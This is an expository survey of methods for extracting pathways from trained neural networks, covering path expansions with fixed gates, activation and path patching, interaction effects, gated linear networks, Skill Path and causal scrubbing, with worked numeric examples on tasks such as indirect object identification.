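# Extracting interpretable pathways from trained neural networks and the independence assumptions behind them

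## What a path is and what independence means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until a network does its task well, but it doesn't reveal what each part of the network does, so researchers try to work that out afterwards. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a language model that refuses a request. The model may refuse because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but only refusal based on toxicity is likely to generalise safely.

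Methods for extracting pathways split a network's computation into routes from input to output and assign each route, or each part of a route, a share of the result. A large network has too many combinations of parts to test them all, so most methods score parts one at a time and then combine the scores. This works to the extent that one part's score does not depend on the state of the others. If two parts do the same job and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so a test that removes one part at a time will miss both.

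### The network as a graph

Mueller and colleagues treat a network as a directed graph without loops. Its nodes are components, which are parts that a method can score individually, such as a neuron or a layer. An edge is the signal that one component sends directly to a later one. A path is one chain of components and edges from input to output, and a pathway is a set of paths treated as one unit. A circuit is a subnetwork claimed to carry out a particular behaviour.

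Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a two-layer network small enough to write out. The layer f₀ takes the input x, and the network adds x back to the result, giving f₀(x) + x. The layer f₁ takes that sum, and the network again adds the sum back. The output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times in this formula, and each occurrence marks one path. The x inside f₀ inside f₁ passes through both layers, the x directly inside f₁ passes through f₁ only, the x inside the outer f₀ passes through f₀ only, and the x that stands alone passes through neither.

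Each further layer of this kind doubles the number of paths. A model with 24 such layers has about 16.8 million paths, and more if we divide the layers into smaller components. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) count roughly 10²⁸ paths in a plain network with 784 inputs and 12 layers of 128 neurons.

Listing the paths does not divide the output among them. Two of the four paths above meet inside f₁, which receives only their sum. If f₁ doubles its input, it returns 2f₀(x) + 2x, so one path contributes 2f₀(x) and the other 2x. But if f₁ returns zero for any input below some threshold, one path may contribute to f₁'s output only because the other raises the sum above the threshold, and there is no obvious way to divide the output between them.

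### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a residual stream: for each token position, a running sum of the original vector and everything that the layers have added to it so far. Each layer contains two blocks, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write its work as two additions:

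x_mid = x + Attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between token positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each position receives from itself and from each earlier position. The head then applies a linear transformation to the weighted mixture and adds the result to the residual stream. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each output of the activation function is the activation of one neuron. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns a higher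 probability to that token coming next.

Both blocks contain gates, quantities that depend on the input and control how much signal passes. The attention pattern is one gate, and a ReLU, a common activation function, is another. A ReLU returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, so for a given input it is either on or off. Transformers also rescale each block's input from the residual stream, a step called layer normalisation. The equations above omit this step, as does much interpretability work, although the scale depends on the whole residual stream vector and so on every component that has added to it.

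Elhage and colleagues call attention heads "independent and additive", which is exactly true of heads in the same layer, since none takes another's output as input and the layer's output is their sum. Their effects on the model's answer need not add up, however, because components add their outputs to a common sum, the residual stream, and non-linear functions then act on that sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, points out that if one adds a vector v to the stream at some layer, the stream at a later layer is not its old value plus v, because every block in between now computes something different.

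### A sentence with one name missing

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The comparison sentences use the same template with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice and no single name is the right answer.

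The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) regard that circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, which is why it is repeatedly used to test newer methods.

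### Patching a component

Patching means replacing an activation with the value it takes on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure:

1. Run the model on one sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other sentence, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute.
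3. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run.

Values can be copied in either direction between the two sentences. Noising puts a component's value from the altered sentence into the run on the original sentence to test whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts its value from the original sentence into the run on the altered sentence to test whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it, and they warn that neither result implies the other.

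Researchers also overwrite activations with zeros, or with an average over many inputs, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records. Zeros remove everything a component carries, including information unrelated to the task. Activations from a second sentence remove only what differs between the two sentences, so the second sentence's wording determines what a method can find. Suppose the altered sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", but one name still occurs twice. A component that registers only that a name is repeated has the same value on both sentences, so patching it has no effect. Patching with activations from the sentence with three different names would reveal it.

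Every patching score also has a context, the state of all the other components while the method scores one of them. In noising, the context is the original run, and in denoising it is the altered run. Many other contexts mix the two. Liu and colleagues count 2ᵏ⁻¹ contexts for each path in a network with k paths, because each of the other paths is either patched or not. Each path in the four-path network above therefore has eight contexts, and a single patching experiment samples one of them.

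To test a whole circuit, researchers patch or remove everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with average activations from the three-name sentences, left the MLP blocks intact, and found that the logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. This test changes well over a hundred heads at once, whereas the searches usually used to select heads change them one at a time. Whether scores for individual heads predict the result of the joint test depends on how the heads interact.

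### Interaction

The interaction between several components is the effect of changing them all together minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Suppose two components, A and B, together determine an output, and neither feeds into the other. Each is 1 in the original run and 0 in the altered run. We remove a component by noising it, which sets it to 0.

Suppose A and B are both 1 and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each separate effect is 0. Removing both takes the output to 0, so the joint effect is 1 and the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. If the output is A AND B, removing either one takes it to 0. The separate effects and the joint effect are all 1, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. If the output is A + B, each separate effect is 1 and the joint effect is 2, so the interaction is 2 −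 (1 + 1) = 0.

We can also start from the altered run, where both components are 0, and restore them. For OR, restoring either component brings the output back, so the individual effects and the joint effect are all 1. For AND, the output comes back only when both are restored, so the individual effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1.

| Output | Remove A, B, both | Interaction | Restore A, B, both | Interaction |
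|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| A + B | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |

The sign changes in this way for any two components side by side. Here f(1,1) is the output with both components at their original values, f(1,0) is the output with only B altered, and so on. Removing the components gives an interaction of f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(1,1) − f(0,0), and restoring them gives the negative of that. A claim that two components have a positive interaction therefore means little unless one knows whether the experiment removed or restored them.

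The table implies that a search that patches one component at a time misses both inputs of an OR when noising and both inputs of an AND when denoising. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which works with the same three cases, proposes running both directions and combining the results. These cases also arise in neural networks. One ReLU neuron that computes max(0, A + B − 1) is an AND, and subtracting its output from A + B gives an OR. In the IOI circuit, backup heads that take over when the usual ones are disabled behave roughly like the spare input of an OR.

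The same arithmetic applies to a component and everything that bypasses it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus the interaction between the component and that bypass, where the interaction has the sign it takes under restoring. For A, this gives 0 = 1 − 1 in the OR example and 1 = 0 + 1 in the AND example. The difference between noising and denoising scores is therefore the interaction, and neither measurement need be faulty when they differ. The interaction is zero if the change of input leaves either side unaffected, or if the two sides' effects on the output add.

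Components on the same path need separate treatment. If A feeds B and only B reaches the output, removing A, B or both has an effect of 1 each time, which looks like an AND. But restoring A, B or both also has an effect of 1 each time, since B recomputes from the restored A. The interaction therefore has the same sign in both cases, whereas the sign would change for an AND. This interaction arises without a gate or threshold because one signal passes through both components, and adding their scores counts it twice. Even a linear network has such interactions, which is an argument for scoring paths.

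With more than two components, every pair, triple and larger group can add its own interaction term. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million possible terms.

### Four assumptions

No method measures all of those terms. Each relies on at least one of four assumptions that make them unnecessary or small:

- Additivity: interactions are zero, so the effect of changing several components is the sum of the effects of changing each one alone.
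- Gates held fixed: attention patterns, ReLU states and similar quantities keep the values they had on the original input, whatever else changes.
- Local linearity: the output changes in proportion to an activation, at the rate given by the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to that activation) at one point.
- Independent resampling: different paths can receive inputs drawn separately from one another, and the mixture still tests the computation that the network normally performs.

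These meanings of independence overlap. If a method freezes every gate, including the scale in layer normalisation, the network becomes a linear function of its input and the contributions of paths add exactly. Elhage and colleagues rely on this when they expand attention-only transformers into sums of paths with the attention pattern held fixed. It is less clear how well such a sum describes a real change of input, because the gates would change too. Additivity is a weaker condition than linearity, since A² + B² is additive in A and B but not linear in either.

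Independent resampling concerns the inputs and uses "independent" in its statistical sense. Two signals are statistically independent if, over some set of inputs, knowing one gives you no information about the other. This property of the data neither implies nor follows from additivity, which is a property of the function that combines the signals. For example, two separate coin flips that feed an OR are independent, but their effects on the output interact. Two signals that are always equal are perfectly correlated, but their effects still add if they feed a sum. A finding that two heads have uncorrelated activations is therefore no evidence that you can score them separately.

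Correlation matters when a method chooses replacement values. If one path carries "Alice, Bob and Charlie" while another carries three different names, the components where they meet receive a combination that no sentence would produce. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this among the paths they replace by feeding the same altered input to all of them. They treat a separate draw for each path as an alternative. Even with a shared input, the paths left alone carry the original sentence, so the network runs on a mixture of two inputs.

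## Writing a network as a sum of paths with its gates held fixed

A ReLU multiplies its input z by a gate g, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Writing every ReLU this way lets us write the output of a network without bias terms as a sum over paths.

Consider a network with a single hidden layer. Hidden unit j receives the inputs xᵢ with weights wⱼᵢ and sends its activation to the output with weight vⱼ. The output is

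y = Σⱼ vⱼ gⱼ (Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ wⱼᵢ gⱼ vⱼ.

Each term on the right is the contribution of one path, from input i through hidden unit j to the output. Deeper networks expand in the same way. A path contributes its input times all the weights and gates along it, so a single closed gate makes its contribution zero. Biases fit the same expansion, because a bias is equivalent to a weight from an extra input that always equals one.

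Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = 2h₁ + h₂

On the input (3, 1), both gates are open and the output is 8. The table compares this with the input (3, 4), once with both gates held open and once with the gates the network sets for that input.

| Path | Input (3, 1) | Input (3, 4), old gates | Input (3, 4), true gates |
|---|---|---|---|
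| x₁ → h₁ → y | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| x₁ → h₂ → y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Raising x₂ only from 1 to 2 would leave both gates open, and the sum with the old gates would still correctly give 7. Once x₂ passes 3, h₁ switches off and the old gates give the wrong output. The contribution of x₁'s path through h₁ then drops from 6 to 0 even though x₁ is still 3, so it depends on an input that isn't on the path.

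We can write this error down in general. For a path p, let Wₚ be the product of its weights, gₚ the product of its gates and xₚ the input where it starts. When the input changes from x to x′, the output changes by

Σₚ gₚ(x) Wₚ (x′ₚ − xₚ) + Σₚ [gₚ(x′) − gₚ(x)] Wₚ x′ₚ.

The left-hand sum is the change in the signal that passes through fixed gates, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the gates changing. Holding the gates fixed means dropping the right-hand sum. In the example, the signal part is −3 and the gate part is +2, which add up to the true change of −1. If we instead freeze the gates at their values on (3, 4), the signal part is +3 and the gate part is −4. The signal part for the same rise in x₂ therefore changes sign depending on which input we use to fix the gates, and nothing about the network makes either choice more correct.

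With the gates fixed, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and gates. Gradient-based path scores, covered in a later section, are based on this sum.

### Attention-only transformers

Elhage and colleagues carry out the same kind of expansion for transformers without MLP blocks, and they leave out layer normalisation. The attention patterns play the part of the ReLU gates. Let tⱼ stand for the token at position j. The matrix E turns a token into a vector in the residual stream, U turns the residual stream into logits, and Mₕ is the linear transformation that head h applies to whatever it moves. Aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight that head h gives to position j when it writes to position i. With one layer, the logits at position i are

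U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) U Mₕ E tⱼ.

The term U E tᵢ is the direct path, which skips every head. It depends only on the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term passes a token tⱼ through one head h and adds the fixed vector U Mₕ E tⱼ, scaled by the attention weight, to the logits.

The attention weights depend on the tokens. Each head scores pairs of positions and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, a function whose outputs are positive and sum to one. Elhage and colleagues remove this dependence by recording the attention patterns in one run and forcing the heads to use them in a second run, which makes the logits in the second run a linear function of the tokens.

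The expansion lets researchers read some of a model's mistakes from its weights. A head's effect splits into two factors: how strongly the current token attends to an earlier token, and what that earlier token adds to the logits. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in one-layer models.

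In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read the outputs of the first-layer heads as well as the tokens. Multiplying out the layers adds a term for every pair of heads, with h in the first layer and k in the second:

Σⱼ (Aₖ Aₕ)(i, j) U Mₖ Mₕ E tⱼ.

Such a pair acts like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns, so two heads that each attend to the previous token compose into one that attends two tokens back.

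At each layer, a path either passes through one of the heads or skips them all. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 13 options per layer and 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, without distinguishing token positions or including the MLP blocks. Only 144 of these paths pass through exactly one head, and 9,504 pass through exactly two. More than three-quarters pass through a head in at least 11 of the 12 layers.

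Fixed attention patterns make it possible to measure how much the longer paths matter without listing them. Elhage and colleagues do this by running the model repeatedly:

1. Run the model normally and record its attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns and replace every head's output with zero, which leaves only the direct path. Save what each head would have written.
3. Run it again with the saved outputs in place of the zeros, which adds the paths through one head. Save the new head outputs.
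4. Repeat, which allows one more head per path each time.

The change in the model's error from one run to the next is the combined effect of all paths of that length. Elhage and colleagues found that the composed heads had little effect in the two-layer model they tested, but speculate that these heads matter more in larger models.

This test covers only the cases where one head passes on content that another head has moved. In the most important interaction between heads in the same model, one head changes where another attends. If the text contains "A B" and the current token is another A, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. It finds B because a first-layer head has copied to each position the identity of the token before it. Freezing the attention patterns turns the first-layer head's influence on them into a constant, so a path sum for the logits credits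 the induction head but not the first-layer head's effect on where it attends.

Elhage and colleagues deal with this by expanding the attention scores separately, into terms that each combine a path to the current position with a path to the attended position. But the scores pass through a softmax before they affect the logits, so the two expansions can't be merged into one sum.

### Layer normalisation and MLP blocks

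This expansion leaves out parts of real transformers, including layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a residual stream vector, divides the result by its standard deviation, and applies learned weights and biases. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The division rescales every path through that normalisation by the same input-dependent factor, which makes it hard to compare the contributions of paths through different sets of layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that researchers could train models with batch normalisation instead, because its scale does not depend on the input after training.

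The MLP blocks are a bigger problem, since they contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many transformers, including GPT-2, use a relative of ReLU called GeLU. GeLU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and rises smoothly from 0 to 1. We could treat Φ(z) as the gate, freeze it, and expand as before. But a GeLU's gate changes whenever z does, while a ReLU's changes only when z crosses zero. At z = 1 the GeLU's gate is 0.84. If z increases to 2, the frozen gate gives an output of 1.68, while the true output is 1.95.

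Attention weights and normalisation scales also vary continuously with the input. If we freeze all of these quantities in a transformer, the path sum is exact for the input we took them from, but generally only approximate for any other input, however similar. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the path sum is exact over a whole region of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that they can't expand through MLP blocks as they do through attention. They suggest expanding up to the MLP neurons' inputs and starting again from their outputs. Attribution graphs, a later method based on learned features, also freeze attention.

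### Networks whose gates come with the data

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, study networks in which the fixed-gate assumption is true by construction. A gated deep linear network is a directed graph whose nodes are layers of neurons and whose edges are weight matrices. Each layer sums the signals on its incoming edges without an activation function. Gates switch whole layers or single edges on and off, and the dataset specifies every gate for every input. The gates therefore don't depend on the weights, and the output is exactly Σₚ gₚ Wₚ xₚ, where Wₚ is now a product of matrices.

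Such a network can still compute non-linear functions, because different inputs open different paths. For example, no linear network can solve XOR, the task of telling whether two binary inputs differ, but a gated network can solve it with four paths, each open for a different one of the four possible inputs. Saxe and colleagues found that this network's training curve closely matched that of an ordinary ReLU network on the same task.

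Although the contributions of the paths add up exactly, the paths don't learn independently. Gradient descent adjusts weight matrices, and one matrix usually lies on several paths. Saxe and colleagues show that the update to an edge is a sum over all the paths through it, and that each path p supplies an error term of

Σʸˣ(p) − Σⱼ Wⱼ Σˣ(j, p).

Here Σʸˣ(p) is the correlation between the target output and the path's input, calculated over the examples on which p is open. The sum subtracts what the paths to that output, including p, already predict. Another path j contributes to the sum only if j and p are open on some of the same examples and their inputs are correlated on those examples. Paths therefore affect one another's training by sharing weights and by predicting the same output. In a network with N paths, training depends on the data only through N input-output correlation matrices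 and up to N² matrices of correlations between path inputs.

Saxe and colleagues simplify these equations by assuming that the correlation matrices are mutually diagonalisable. Each input layer and each output layer must have a single set of directions that all its paths share, and each input direction must be correlated only with its matching output direction. The weights must also start out aligned with these directions. Under these conditions, the directions never mix, and the network trains like a collection of one-dimensional networks, one per direction. In simulations of a task with several input and output domains, training from an aligned start matched the theory exactly, and training from small random weights matched it closely.

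In the simplified equations, shared edges also learn faster because every path through an edge adds a term to its update. In the simulated task, the input arrives in one of M input domains and the network must produce the answer in one of M output domains. Gates open the relevant input and output edges, and all M² routes share one hidden edge. If training covers every route, each input edge lies on M paths and the hidden edge lies on M². Gated networks can also solve this task with a separate pathway for each route, but these pathways learn more slowly. When shared and separate pathways coexist in one network, the shared ones reduce the error first and come to dominate, which Saxe and colleagues describe as a race.

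Which pathways learn fastest affects how the network generalises. On versions of the task built from images of handwritten digits and from small photographs, networks with small initial weights handled untrained routes about as well as trained ones once training covered roughly 40% of the routes. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained routes but failed on the others.

### Matching a trained ReLU network

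An ordinary ReLU network's gates are determined by its own weights rather than supplied with its data, so they can change during training. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) look for a gated linear network that gives the same output as a given ReLU network on every example throughout training. One always exists, because we can record when each ReLU is on and use the record as the gates. But this copy may have as many gating patterns as the original has neurons, so it is no easier to understand. They therefore look for a match with as few gating patterns as possible. Neurons that share a pattern form one pathway. To calculate how the pathways learn, Jarvis and colleagues also assume that the correlations are mutually diagonalisable and that the weights align with the corresponding directions.

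The first example is a version of XOR with a third input that separates the two classes by a margin of 2Δ. A network can solve this task with two pathways, one for each class, or with four, one for each example. The two-pathway network learns faster when Δ is above √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the four-pathway network learns faster when Δ is below it. The ReLU network's learning matched that of the faster one. When Δ was positive but below the threshold, it therefore learned a non-linear solution even though a linear one would have worked.

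In the main experiment by Jarvis and colleagues, the input names an object and one of three contexts, and a ReLU network has to output the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context, and three other blocks each apply in only one. They matched the ReLU network with a gated network that has one common pathway, open on every example, and three pathways that are each open in two of the three contexts. No neuron in the ReLU network was specific to a single context. A gated network with single-context pathways, which would be a natural guess, learned more slowly, and its loss curve did not match the ReLU network's.

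A pathway that is open in two contexts learns from the examples in both. A pathway's learning speed depends on the strength of the correlations between its inputs and the target outputs. Jarvis and colleagues prove that removing an input feature or an output label cannot increase the strongest of these correlations. They also argue that their match is unique, apart from symmetries such as reordering the neurons. This argument is partly numerical because its last step compares simulated loss curves for the two remaining candidates.

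This result makes it harder to interpret pathways one at a time. Each context pathway produces values for all three context-specific blocks, including those that don't apply in the current context, and the other pathways cancel the resulting errors. The contributions add up exactly to the network's output, but no single context pathway's contribution looks like a sensible answer. Removing one pathway makes the errors it was cancelling reappear in the output.

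The pattern continued with four and five contexts, where each context pathway was open in all contexts but one. It also held with a second hidden layer, where the first layer's neurons stayed on for every example and only the second layer did any gating. The match was looser here because the weights aligned with the data at different times in different runs.

Jarvis and colleagues point out that the method is useful only if a few pathways are enough, and that the gates may be hard to identify. They test it only on small, synthetic tasks. It is not yet known whether the gates of a language model would reduce to a similarly short list of patterns.

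### Skill Path

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to extract paths from a complete transformer, GPT-2 small, with its MLP blocks included. An MLP block's response to the sum of the residual stream X and the attention output is not the sum of its responses to the parts. They make up the difference with a compensation term:

MLP(X + Attention(X)) = MLP(X) + MLP(Attention(X)) + compensation.

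They split the attention output into heads in the same way. Each layer then becomes a sum of 29 components:

- the residual stream itself
- the 12 attention heads
- the MLP applied to the residual stream
- the MLP applied to each of the 12 heads' outputs
- two compensation terms
- a bias term

Chen and colleagues describe this decomposition as linear and lossless. Any function has a lossless decomposition of this form, because the compensation terms are defined as whatever the other terms leave out.

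Suppose the MLP is a single ReLU that receives 3 from the residual stream and −1 from a head. Its output is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, but the separate terms sum to 3 + 0 = 3, so the compensation is −1. If the head contributes +1 instead, the output and the sum of the separate terms are both 4, so the compensation is 0. The compensation is therefore the interaction between the residual stream and the head, measured by restoring them from a baseline of zero.

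The decomposition is linear only in that the layer's output is a sum of 29 vectors. Most of those vectors are still non-linear functions of the layer's input, because attention patterns, normalisation scales and MLP activations all change with it. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the compensation as "dynamic and related to the input". It also assumes that every edge of the compensation terms is always present, so the search never tests the part of the network containing these interactions.

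The decomposition doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' claim that removing a path leaves the components outside it unaffected. Removing a head changes any compensation term that includes it, and the next layer's non-linear functions act on the whole residual stream, without a separate term for each sender. Separating paths that span several layers therefore still requires the additivity that the decomposition was supposed to provide.

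The earlier version prunes the graph with a greedy search. It goes through the components in turn, sets their incoming edges to zero one at a time, and removes an edge if the model's most likely next token stays the same. This removed about 69% of the paths, while going through the sending components instead removed only 9%. The order in which the search visited the receiving components made little difference. If either of two edges is enough to produce the prediction, a greedy search deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other. The 2026 version uses the patching search from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* by default.

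Pruning keeps everything the model needs for a given text, including parts unrelated to the skill under study. To isolate the skill, Chen and colleagues run pruning on three texts for each example. For induction, the original text might be "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese", which the model continues with "lesson". The background text, "chinese lesson 1.2: The", removes the repetition, and a third text contains only the last token, "chinese". A path's score is the fraction of examples in which it survives pruning on the original text but on neither of the others. Paths that score above a threshold become skill paths. The score measures how often a path survives, not how much patching it changes the output.

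Chen and colleagues apply the method to three skills: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (continuing a pattern set by worked examples in the prompt). The main components for the previous-token skill are mostly in the early layers, those for induction extend to about the middle of the network, and those for in-context learning are at almost every depth. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74% also belong to the previous-token skill, compared with 19% for circuits from the patching search alone. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that complex skills build on simpler ones.

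Skill paths leave out the rest of the computation, so they can't reproduce the model's output on their own. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the usual faithfulness test with one that removes the skill paths from the pruned graph and measures how often the model still makes its original prediction. Removing the 325 to 622 paths of one skill reduced this rate to 8% or less. Removing 500 random paths reduced it to between 18% and 30%, and removing only 50 random paths reduced it to between 46% and 62%. Random removal is bound to do damage because the pruning has already discarded most of what the prediction didn't need.

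Removing any one skill's paths also destroyed performance on the examples for every other skill, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overlap between the skills. In a more informative test, reported in the earlier version, they removed only the paths that belonged to another skill and not to the example's own, and the model kept its prediction at least 81% of the time. This is better evidence that the paths are specific to their skills, although some of the removed paths may not have been in the example's pruned graph, in which case removing them would have had no effect.

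## Finding paths by replacing activations

A path sum is exact only while its gates stay fixed. Patching avoids this restriction because the network recomputes its gates after every replacement. But patching a component changes every path through it, so the result doesn't show which path mattered.

In the earlier two-layer network, with output f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, let f₀(z) = 2z and f₁(z) = max(0, z − 2). On the original input, x = 1, the output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Replacing only f₀'s output with its value on the altered input, x = 0, lowers the network's output to 1. This drop of 3 combines two effects, because f₀'s output goes both to f₁ and directly to the final sum.

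### Path patching

Wang and colleagues separated such effects in their IOI study by changing only what one head sent to chosen later heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend this to any set of paths. Their hypotheses take the form "only these paths matter", and they test one as follows:

1. Start at the output and work backwards. Wherever several components read the same value, copy the part of the network that computes it, so that each reader has its own copy. The graph becomes a tree in which every path starts from its own copy of the input.
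2. Feed the original input to the copies on the paths that supposedly matter, and the altered input to all the others.
3. Run the tree and compare its output with the network's normal output.

For the two-layer network, the tree computes

f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄.

Setting all four copies to x gives the normal output. To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, we change only x₁ to 0, and the network's output falls from 4 to 3. Changing only x₃ to 0 lowers it from 4 to 2. The drop of 3 therefore splits into 1 through f₁ and 2 through the direct route.

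The split works here because those two paths meet only in the final sum. But the paths from x₁ and x₂ meet inside f₁, where changing either one alone causes a drop of 1 in the output, and so does changing both. Their interaction is −1, as for the AND. Copying the network lets us change each path separately, but the effects of those changes don't necessarily add.

A deep network has too many paths to write out the whole tree. But every copy receives one of only two inputs, so many branches compute the same value, which the software can calculate once and reuse.

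Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. An attention head reads a query from the current position, a key from each position it might attend to, and a value that it copies from there. According to the simplest account of induction, the two induction heads take their queries and values straight from the tokens and their keys from a head that attends to the previous token. A hypothesis is scored by how much of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error it preserves, example by example, as a percentage. The claim about values scored 64.1%, the claim about keys 53.3% and the claim about queries 48.7%. Tested together, the three claims scored only 28.2%.

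These scores also show that the replacements interact. The three claims separately leave 35.9%, 46.7% and 51.3% unexplained, a total of 133.9%, but the combined hypothesis leaves 71.8% unexplained. Some of this gap may come from scoring with absolute differences, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the joint run but not in the sum.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths to the hypothesis to include first-layer heads that attend to their own position and to let the induction heads match up to three tokens instead of one. They found that one of the heads also repeats earlier tokens regardless of what preceded them. After they added paths for this, the score reached 73.5%.

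A high score means the chosen paths are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but other paths may also produce it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority of the components explains the output perfectly, so a researcher who prefers small hypotheses will tend to leave out the rest.

### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where relevant information travels, but not what it represents. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method that tests both. A hypothesis in this method consists of the network's graph, a second graph of steps simple enough for a person to understand, and a map that assigns each step to a component. Path patching is the special case with no claims about what the components represent.

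Suppose the input is a list of three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is; the third number and component C are irrelevant. If this is right, we can run the network on (5, 6, 7) and replace A's output with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. We can also replace C's output with its value on any input.

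The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Pick a reference input from the dataset and start at the output.
2. For each relevant component that feeds the current one, draw a random input on which the corresponding step has the same value as on the reference input. Repeat the procedure for that component, with the new input as its reference.
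3. For the irrelevant components that feed the current one, draw one random input and use their values on it.
4. Compute the output from these values, average the performance over many runs, and compare it with the network's normal performance.

Redwood Research tested this on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. In one version of the hypothesis, two heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and whether the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Versions that also specified how some of these heads get their information recovered 84% or 88% of performance. The most detailed version specified this for all three heads and recovered 72%. Testing it meant combining up to 51 different inputs in a single run. On induction, a simple hypothesis recovered 35% and a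 refined one 86%.

It is hard to say how good these numbers are. In a later comment on the post, one of the method's developers wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret such percentages. They suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

### When paths receive separate inputs

Path patching uses one altered input throughout, whereas causal scrubbing draws a separate random input for each component and shares it among all the irrelevant components that feed that component. It also draws separate replacements for different relevant components. This is the independent resampling assumption, limited to inputs that agree on everything specified in the hypothesis.

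That assumption fails in the following example. The input contains an answer a and an unrelated number n, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. One component computes P = a + n, another computes Q = a − n, and the network outputs P + Q = 2a. A positive output means the answer is 1. The hypothesis is that P and Q each represent a and that n is irrelevant.

If we replace n with the same random value in both components, it still cancels and the output is 2a. Causal scrubbing draws n separately for P and for Q, so the output becomes 2a + n₁ − n₂. When a = 1, this is 0 in a quarter of runs, which favors neither answer. The cancellation depends on n being the same in both components, and separate draws remove that correlation.

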